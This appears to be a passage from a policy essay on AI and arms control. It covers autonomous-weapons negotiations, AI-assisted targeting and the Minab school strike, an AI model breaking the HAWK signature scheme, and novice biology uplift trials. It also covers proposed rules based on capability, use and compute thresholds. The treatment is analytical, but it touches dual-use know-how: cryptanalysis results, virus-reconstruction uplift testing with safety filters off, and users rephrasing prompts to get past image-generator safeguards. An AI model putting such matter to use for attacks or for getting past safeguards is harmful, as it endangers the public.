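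According to the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed*, an analysis of Russian policy, Russia already argues that autonomous weapons may reduce civilian harm by identifying military targets better than people under pressure can. Manufacturers similarly offered self-destructing mines and more reliable bomblets as ways to reduce civilian harm.

The M85 bomblet is a reason to doubt such claims until somebody has checked them in combat. The law also requires more than recognising a target. An attacker must spare soldiers who are surrendering and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. A fault in one program may also appear in thousands of weapons at once. These objections are strong today, but they concern what machines cannot yet do well, and AI is improving quickly.

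### Human dignity and human control

Rosert and Sauer therefore proposed arguing from human dignity. On this view, a machine that kills someone because sensor data match a profile treats that person as an object, which is wrong even if the person is a soldier and the machine never makes a mistake.

Critics can reply that killing someone with an artillery shell doesn't respect their dignity either. Supporters would say that a person at least decided to shell those people or that place. This is a real difference, but a small one when a gunner shells a wood without knowing who is in it. It is also hard to tell civilians to accept a greater risk of death so that a human makes the decision.

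The argument from dignity does help define the scope of a rule, because it applies to weapons that target people and not to missile defences. Campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) both want a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The ICRC (2026) also gives a more practical reason, warning that governments and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse such weapons in ways that lead to more violations of the law.

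Their second proposal was to require human control instead of banning a category of weapon. This positive duty would apply to an army's people whatever weapon they used. For the drone described above, lawyers would ask whether the commander knew what it would attack, limited the area and time of its use, and could call it off. They would not need to decide whether the drone is an "autonomous weapon".

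A duty to maintain meaningful human control suits a function that software can switch on and off, but the phrase "meaningful human control" is vague. One government may take "control" to mean that a person approves each strike, while another may take it to mean that someone set the limits of the mission the day before. The campaign had already begun to adopt the idea of such a duty when Rosert and Sauer wrote. Human Rights Watch (2022) later combined it with two bans, one on weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control and one on weapons that target people. All other autonomous weapons would have to remain under meaningful human control.

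Rosert and Sauer's third proposal was to challenge the consensus rule inside the CCW. They pointed out that consensus there is a tradition that the convention does not necessarily require, so members could try to decide by majority vote.

### What the experts agreed

The CCW has discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a minority that included the United States and Russia used the consensus rule to block steps towards new law at the 2021 review conference. In 2023 the members gave an expert group the more definite task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group could therefore draft rules, but the members had not agreed that the rules would be binding.

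The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft and revised it after each round of talks. It follows what diplomats call a two-tier approach, in which states would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with existing international law and regulate the others (Reuters, 2026). The December 2025 version, *Rolling Text* (2025), also calls for legal reviews. A separate clause covers later modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets, which is useful because a software update can turn one kind of weapon into another.

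The experts also settled on a working description of the weapon. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the description depends on what a system "is capable of", and that the group had considered wording based on the system's purpose or primary function but had not adopted it. This avoids the problem with "primarily designed" in the incendiary weapons protocol, because a manufacturer could not escape the description by calling an autonomous mode secondary.

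The chair also distinguished between two ways of choosing targets. Officers who identify a particular enemy formation and send a weapon against it have chosen the targets themselves. But a weapon set to attack a class of objects, such as tanks, still counts as autonomous if it selects which ones to hit. The two cases may be hard to tell apart in practice, for instance when the formation has moved and other vehicles have taken its place.

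The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the report's statement that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. But the United States, Russia and others had insisted on cuts. The final text no longer mentions the design and development of the weapons, ethical considerations, or whether a system is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The argument from dignity thus had little effect on the states that could block the text.

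Even the duty of human control may require less than it seems to. Before the report was adopted, Türkiye stated for the record that references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond the existing law of war and do not require constant direct control. Human Rights Watch had complained in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the draft's first five prohibitions largely repeated existing law.

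### Whether existing law is enough

The United States and Russia have reasons for their positions beyond wanting to avoid restrictions. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States said that the law of war already provides prohibitions and regulations for autonomous weapons, and that states should spell out how these apply. It and several other countries had submitted draft articles that do this. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the United States also worries that a treaty would deprive the countries that obey it of legitimate and even life-saving uses of the technology. The United States prefers voluntary guidelines based on Pentagon policy.

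Russia says that states should not put highly automated weapons in a "special" category requiring immediate bans. In 2025 it argued that automation allows these weapons to stay selective and accurate in fast-moving combat, and said it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. It also relies on national legal reviews and complains that states have never agreed on a definition of these weapons.

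Both governments are right that existing law covers autonomous weapons. A commander who releases a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians already violates that law. A new treaty would not restrain a country that refused to join it.

According to Jurist, the majority replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. For example, the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and to cancel an attack if it turns out to be unlawful, but it does not specify how much a commander must know in advance when a machine will choose the target three hours later. Two military lawyers could in good faith reach different answers, and nothing obliges them to agree, because each state reviews its own weapons.

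Explaining how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, as the United States suggests, would help. The two sides mainly disagree about whether that explanation should be binding and whether it should also forbid weapons that target people. The majority has the better case for making it binding, because a government can abandon a voluntary guideline whenever it likes, as the United States did with its own policy on mines. Whether to forbid weapons that target people is a choice about new law, which existing law cannot settle.

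### The Seventh Review Conference

Many states supported a treaty by the time of the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, but the counts of support measure different things. By September, 76 states had backed negotiations on a legally binding instrument, 70 of them members of the CCW. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for a resolution urging the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Only Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). But an "instrument" can be voluntary, so that vote overstates the support for a treaty. During the conference, the campaign published a count titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, which according to Jurist also includes states that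 were only open to negotiating one.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 30 days spread over 2027 and 2028.

The conference began badly. Diplomats had expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, and on Monday it blocked the agenda. Schialer's plan nevertheless had the support of a clear majority early in the week. Løvold, who favours a treaty, has published a detailed account of how the wording changed:

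- By Thursday evening "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon delegates saw a proposal to negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Nobody seemed sure what a framework protocol was.
- During the night this became a "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then one without that presumption.
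- At about two in the morning the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. On Saturday 21 November the conference agreed that the expert group would "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The members will decide afterwards whether to make it a binding protocol.

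The change of verb probably matters less than campaigners feared, because a mandate to "elaborate" can still lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the convention five years later. However, that resolution specified a convention, while the CCW's decision leaves the legal force of the outcome open. The decision also keeps the consensus rule, so the United States or Russia can still block a treaty after two years of drafting.

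The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant step forward. He told AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026) that the work should establish which weapons the law of war forbids and which ones states can regulate. So the two-tier idea has survived, although the decision no longer mentions it. The Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

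### Ways around the veto

Article 8 of the CCW allows members to start negotiations without consensus. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), any group of members can propose a new protocol in writing. If a majority of the 128 members (at least 65) agree, the UN must call a negotiating conference open to all states. The 70 members that had backed negotiations by September would be enough if all of them were willing to act against American and Russian wishes.

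The difficulty would come when states tried to adopt a protocol. Under the convention, such a conference adopts protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents would insist on consensus again. Supporters could answer, as Rosert and Sauer do, that consensus is only a habit, but they would have to win that argument over procedure before they could vote on a rule.

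The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single state could block it from opening negotiations. In 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, the Assembly adopted it by vote within days. The Assembly has also begun to discuss autonomous weapons, and Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted 96 states at its consultations in New York in May 2025. Russia objects to moving the subject out of the CCW, and some of the 163 governments that voted to hold negotiations there might not support negotiations in the Assembly without the major powers.

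The third possibility is for one government to invite willing states to a separate process, as Canada and Norway did. Conditions for this are much better than in 2020. More than half the world's governments support a treaty, a draft text exists, and Norway has called for a strong mandate to negotiate prohibitions and regulations. The seven states that proposed a protocol could lead, though they asked for a process inside the CCW. In August the UN and the Red Cross still said that the November conference offered "the clearest path available", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, but the conference's outcome has made that harder to maintain.

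A treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would probably do less at first than the mine ban did, because its members would have far fewer weapons to destroy. Some of the countries that need autonomous weapons most are at war or expect to be, and the governments that recently left the Mine Ban Treaty are unlikely to accept a new limit that Russia refuses. The treaty would affect the many countries that have not yet bought such weapons more, along with companies hoping to sell to them.

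Waiting for the CCW also has drawbacks, because the text became weaker in both September and November, and armies will keep buying these weapons until 2028. States that leave could start from the draft before the September cuts. They could also require human control. Many armies say they already exercise it, so they would find this duty easier to accept than a ban on every weapon that can attack on its own.

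## AI presented as an improvement to existing tools

The Geneva talks cover weapons that attack without a further human decision. Most military AI falls outside them because its makers and buyers present it as a better version of something people already use, such as a database, a search engine or a skilled analyst. According to the enhancement argument, such a tool needs no new rules because those for the old tool still apply. Governments defended armed drones in much the same way, describing them as aircraft without a pilot on board.

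### How the argument works

Anyone who makes the argument has to choose a tool to compare the AI with, say what the AI leaves unchanged, and name a rule that already covers it. The table gives a typical version for three areas.

| Area | Existing tool | What supposedly stays the same | Rule that supposedly suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Analysts with maps and databases | An officer decides, and the missile is an ordinary one | The duty to verify targets |
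| Code-breaking and hacking | Skilled mathematicians and hackers | Experts have always looked for flaws | Public review of new codes, private warnings about flaws, computer crime laws |
| Biology | Search engines and textbooks | The information is public, and lab work takes practice | The ban on biological weapons, laboratory safety rules |

How much AI appears to improve on existing tools depends heavily on which tool it is compared with. A chatbot that explains laboratory methods is a modest improvement on a search engine, but a large one for someone who could never have hired a private tutor with a doctorate. The fair comparison is with what its users could actually have used instead.

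An AI decision-support system proposes or ranks targets, while a person formally decides. If a government accepts that such a system only improves existing tools, it may never give it the legal review that Article 36 requires for new weapons and methods of warfare, because the system is arguably neither. However, the government's lawyers could decide that the software is part of a method of warfare. The experts on autonomous weapons don't deal with these systems either, as long as a person has to approve each attack. If the software only gives advice, responsibility for a mistake stays with the user who followed it.

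Treating AI as an improvement to existing tools is often reasonable. Armies replace their radios, gun sights and maps all the time, and none of these needs its own treaty. The argument fails only if the old rule depended on something the new tool takes away.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets. American forces used it in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that the system helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

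That is one target every 86 seconds, too fast for one officer to check each one carefully. But fifty officers working in parallel could have spent 72 minutes on each target, so the speed alone doesn't prove that nobody looked carefully. We would also need to know how many people checked the targets and what they looked at.

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. According to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), a UN mission reported 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

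The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March but had not released its findings by late November, so what we know about the cause comes mostly from officials who spoke to reporters. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that a related intelligence review was held up. According to a detailed summary by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), American intelligence had listed the site as a military facility years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch, and an American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database.

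Officials also blamed overreliance on Maven. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, had expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence. Palantir also says there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reports in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

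Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, also believes that a person made the final decision. They may well be right, but a person can make the final decision without a real chance to notice the mistake.

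Erfan's headline overstates AI's role. The officials also blamed old intelligence and staff cuts, and the article itself mentions a gutted office for protecting civilians. Armies made such mistakes before they had AI. In 1999, American bombers destroyed part of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners mistook it for a Yugoslav arms agency, and their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. Software that compared every target with recent satellite images might have saved the school in Minab. So the strike is not good evidence that AI makes targeting worse overall.

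The Iran school strike does, however, expose a problem with saying that responsibility stays with the user. Some users thought Maven was checking for old information, but its maker says it was never meant to do this. An analyst who builds a target file by hand knows that nobody else has checked it. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

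Speed also changes how much harm a given error rate causes. Suppose one target in a hundred is wrong, with or without AI. A staff that prepares 100 targets a day makes one mistake a day, and a staff that prepares 1,000 makes ten. If the army would have attacked the same targets anyway, only more slowly, the total number of mistakes is the same. But a slower army has time to learn from its first mistake, and it may stop sooner or leave doubtful targets alone.

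### The price of breaking a code

Code-breaking injures nobody directly, so the principles of unnecessary suffering and distinction barely apply to it. The argument that AI improves existing tools seems strongest here, because people have always tried to break codes, and code designers invite them to try.

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method computers use to prove that a message or website is genuine. Its designers had entered it in an American competition for schemes that would withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Then Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that this took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who ran the model knew theoretical computer science but was no expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave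 advice on organising the work.

The attack uses a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK's keys. Earlier work had proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker who could find it efficiently, but had not shown whether anyone could. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38. At a billion steps a second, that is a drop from about 585 years to less than five minutes. Larger versions are still impractical to attack. But restoring the lost security would have required doubling the size of the keys, which would have removed much of HAWK's appeal, and the designers withdrew it.

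Writing for the security company Entrust, Wetmore (2026) argues in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* that the review process worked. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, a month before publishing it. People find such flaws too. In an earlier round of the same effort, researchers broke another candidate, SIKE, in an hour on a laptop.

A change in cost becomes a change in kind when somebody was relying on the old cost. Codes are the clearest example, because users call a code secure only if breaking it would take too long. The $100,000 is the cost of something else, namely finding the flaw. Standards agencies have relied on the fact that few people can do this and that many of them publish what they find. If years of public review turned up nothing, a hostile government had probably found nothing either. That inference is weaker if a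 non-specialist can buy the search. On the other hand, the agency can buy it as well, and $100,000 is cheap for testing a code that millions of people will use. (It is also the price of a success, and a search that fails costs money too.)

So I would not count HAWK itself as a change in kind. A better reason for worry is how long people take to check and repair what AI finds. Mythos also sped up an attack on a weakened version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere, by a factor of at least 200. The model took a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that the method was correct. Anthropic adds that AI already finds software bugs faster than people can sort and fix them. The custom of warning a software maker privately before publishing a flaw depends on the maker being able to fix it in the meantime.

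### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

Biologists use "uplift" to mean how much better people do with AI than without it. Most trials compare AI with ordinary internet search, the same baseline used in the enhancement argument.

In the largest laboratory trial, held in the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

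Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

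So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. With the rates they got, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

AI made much more difference to work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose about three and a half times, from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with AI. Reviews such as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeat the headline figure that AI users were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four task sets where experts had also been tested.

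The usual explanation for the gap between the two trials is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn at the bench rather than from a text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) casts doubt on this by reanalysing participants' notebooks and conversations from the laboratory trial for one task, joining pieces of DNA. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded. But many had asked for right and wrong pieces together and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been 41% instead of 21%. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

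The trial's result is therefore fair evidence about mid-2025 models but poor evidence about late-2026 models. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, add that the simplest way to misuse biology needs only basic laboratory skills. More than half of the novices managed the cell-growing task without AI, which gives this claim some support. Novices may also be the wrong people to study. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents let experts test far more designs than before.

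A company can also make its model look safe by changing what it is compared with. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial of whether the company's model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The trial compared the model with a rival AI model, Kimi K3, rather than with internet search. That comparison makes sense for measuring how much danger one more release adds. But if each of five successive models makes success 1.3 times as likely as the one before, every company can truthfully report a small increase even though success has become 3.7 times as likely overall.

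### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against treating AI as exceptional. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI with electricity and the internet. They accept that it may transform society, but reject the view of it as a separate, superintelligent species. They argue that after a method is invented, people still need time to build products, adopt them and change how they work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

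The laboratory trial fits their account well. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that one OpenAI model had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But novices with access to such models still mostly failed at the laboratory work.

But Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest heavily in resilience, meaning many separate defences spread across society, and not just rely on existing rules. In their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they call attempts to keep AI out of the wrong hands brittle because such attempts depend on a single chokepoint. They also warn that governments that neglect resilience may be forced into these measures anyway.

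Critics object to the word "normal" as well as the prediction. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, treats calling AI "normal" as a rhetorical move, much as weapons scholars treat framing. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That suspicion may be right, but the reason for the essay's popularity doesn't affect whether its claims are true.

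The more serious objection is that scale, speed and the loss of human judgment can create harms that the old tool never caused. One faulty database entry can pass through a system that thousands of people trust. Flaws can pile up faster than anyone repairs them. An officer can approve a list without understanding it. None of these harms requires superintelligence, so someone could accept most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about AI and still think a particular rule has stopped working.

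### A test that both sides could accept

Existing rules often rely on a limit of the old tool, even if nobody wrote it down. For example, preparing a target took hours, few people could find flaws in code, and building a virus took years of training. A fair test would identify that limit and then measure, in realistic conditions, whether the rule still works once AI has removed it. The system's defenders and critics would have to agree beforehand on the comparison and on what result would change their minds. Defenders could then win even if the system was very powerful, and critics would not have to prove that AI is a new kind of thing.

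An army could test targeting software in an exercise by planting twenty errors in the target files, such as a school listed as a barracks, and having two staffs check the files at wartime pace, one with the software and one without. If the staff with the software catches 18 errors and the other catches 17, the argument that the software improves an existing tool holds for that system. If the staff with the software catches only nine, the duty to verify targets no longer protects people as it did. The army would also have to count mistakes per day, since a faster staff can make fewer mistakes per target and still hit more schools. The pace must be realistic, because the M85 bomblet did well in its makers' tests but failed more often in combat.

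For cryptography, the test would be whether defenders can repair a flaw before attackers are likely to find and use it. HAWK passes easily because nobody was using it, but a cipher built into millions of devices might fail because the devices take years to replace.

Biology comes closest to having an agreed threshold. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. The models of mid-2025 were probably well below that threshold, since the plausible range for their uplift ended at 2.62. A new trial of the same size would very probably detect a fivefold effect, which would raise the share of participants who finish from about 7% to 33%. The trial should keep internet search as the comparison,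 use current models, and include people with some training in biology. Whether fivefold is the right threshold is a judgment about acceptable risk, which the two sides would have to settle before seeing the results.

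## What a limit on an AI capability could attach to

If a test shows that an old rule stops working once people have AI, somebody has to write a new one and decide what it covers. Negotiators of weapons treaties have based rules on five criteria, each of which has an equivalent for AI: what a weapon is designed for, what it does to people, how an army uses it, whether it exceeds a technical limit, and whether a person must act before it kills.

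### When a limit on AI is desirable and feasible

Scharre and Lamberth compared past arms control efforts to judge which limits on military AI might work. They first ask whether states would want a limit, which depends on how horrible a weapon seems compared with its military value. A weapon can seem horrible because it injures people cruelly, might start a war by accident, or might disrupt society. They then ask whether the limit is feasible, which requires a clear line between what states may and may not do, a way to see whether others respect it, and preferably few countries whose agreement is essential.

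It is hard to draw a clear line around AI and hard to see whether a weapon uses it. Governments disagree about what counts as AI, and nobody can tell from the outside which software a drone is running. Scharre and Lamberth therefore think a ban on all military AI is infeasible, but they think states could agree to limit particular applications.

### Design purpose

The protocol on incendiary weapons covers munitions "primarily designed" to burn things or people. A lawmaker could similarly forbid AI systems designed to break into computers. That would work against a company that trains a model on stolen passwords and advertises it to criminals, but it would work less well against a general model that finds security flaws and also writes accounting software. Project Ploughshares calls such technologies "omni-use" because armies, businesses and private individuals all use them for many purposes.

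Under EU law, the provider determines what an AI system is intended for, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains when it defines safety functions. A company could therefore escape a rule based on purpose by describing its product differently.

Investigators trying to establish what an AI model was designed to do would have some advantages over critics of white phosphorus shells. A company leaves records of the data it chose and the behaviour it rewarded in training, and a court can demand them. But buyers can retrain some models, so a model's purpose may change after the sale.

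### Effects and listed traits

A rule about effects applies regardless of what the maker intended. The Red Cross tried this approach with its medical criteria for unnecessary suffering, and states rejected it. Article 36's *Science, technology and weaponization* (2017) argues for reading existing rules flexibly, so that they cover new technologies with effects people already find unacceptable, such as blinding. It also warns that categorical boundaries are hard to draw when a technology changes in small steps.

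A rule about actual harm applies only after someone has suffered it, so lawmakers who want to prevent a catastrophe write rules about what a system could do. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an American bill of this kind, which Congress has not passed. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Anyone who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

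The bill would also outlaw any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is the ability to hack into computers. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the sponsors' own press release attributes both traits to existing models. If the press release is right, the bill would outlaw the leading companies' current products.

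The sponsors may want to stop those companies anyway, but *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and only a temporary pause on other advanced AI. If today's models already have forbidden traits, they would still be illegal after the pause ended. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus (2026) accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary and wants an AI agency, but opposes a permanent ban that the United States would impose on itself alone.

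Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Even this narrower bill would need a way to measure recursive self-improvement. Reason cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with research. People could argue for a long time about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research. METR's researchers also report that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

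Test results also depend on how much computing power a model may use. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, shows that raising the limit changes which tasks an AI agent can solve and how fast the field seems to be moving. A model might fail to break into a network with $10 of computing and succeed with $1,000, so a law would have to specify the budget as well as the test. The negotiators of the laser protocol could define blindness with an eye chart that doctors already used, but there is no such standard for dangerous AI.

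### A particular use: the ban on "nudification"

Protocol III forbids air forces to drop napalm on an inhabited town but lets them own it. The EU has taken a similar approach to "nudification", the use of AI to make realistic nude or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban is part of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, and also covers child sexual abuse material. It applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

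The politics of the EU's ban on AI "nudifier" apps resembled those of a successful campaign to ban a weapon, but moved faster. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) describes worldwide outrage earlier in the year over images made by Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, Michael McNamara, who helped negotiate the law, said the apps hurt "real people, overwhelmingly women". Because people had already been hurt, nobody had to show a statistical risk or imagine a future victim. Governments also gave up nothing they needed, much as armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers.

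The wording combines several kinds of rule. Companies may not sell a system intended to make such images. They also may not sell one for which these images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. An organisation that uses an AI system may not use it to make such images, whatever the system's intended purpose.

If a company makes an image generator for advertising, but ordinary users can get forbidden images by rephrasing a request, the company can't use the intended purpose as an excuse. It must have safeguards that match the state of the art and demonstrably work, and it must respond when people report a way around them. A similar clause in Protocol III would have covered white phosphorus shells, because burns are a foreseeable result of firing them over a town.

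The law also addresses a version of the enhancement argument. It exempts the "mere enhancement" of an existing intimate image, such as adjusting the brightness or changing the background, but an edit that exposes more of the body is illegal, whatever the software company calls it. The exemption depends on whether the edit adds to the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

The ban has gaps. It does not stop companies from developing the ability to make such images. A model's maker may not be responsible if someone downloads the model and retrains it to remove its safeguards, provided that took significant technical work. The AI Act's rules for users also exclude personal, non-professional activity, so a man who makes fake nudes of a colleague at home would face criminal law instead. A large company risks a fine of €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026,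 *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). That should matter to any company that does business in Europe, but less to an anonymous website abroad. The ban is too new for anyone to know how well it works.

### Training compute as a threshold

The cluster munitions treaty exempts weapons partly by the number and weight of their bomblets, and the missile export regime uses a 500-kilogram payload limit. For AI, lawmakers can count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually called training compute. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of word fragments it learns from. A model with 500 billion parameters that learns from 30 trillion fragments takes about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the 10^26 threshold in California's law on advanced AI. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic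 risk if its training takes more than 10^25 operations.

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, and a regulator can compare that figure with the number of chips and the electricity used. They don't have to agree on what the model can do. For years training compute was also a reasonable guide to ability, because the best models generally took the most compute.

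A limit based on training compute alone may miss capable models. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to a Chinese news report (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules.

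"Most" allows for exceptions, and another forum user points out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that Anthropic's largest models could still be using more. A threshold of 10^26 may therefore still cover the most powerful model but miss several others nearly as capable.

Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. The change would help, but only for a time. If the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, what takes 10^26 operations today would take about 4 × 10^24 in three years, well under the new threshold. If lawmakers keep lowering the threshold, it will also cover more harmless models. A threshold is therefore better for deciding which developers a regulator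 should examine than for deciding what to forbid.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a threshold based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This threshold would take better algorithms into account. Companies would agree on a series of limits and not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures on Anthropic's behalf but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable.

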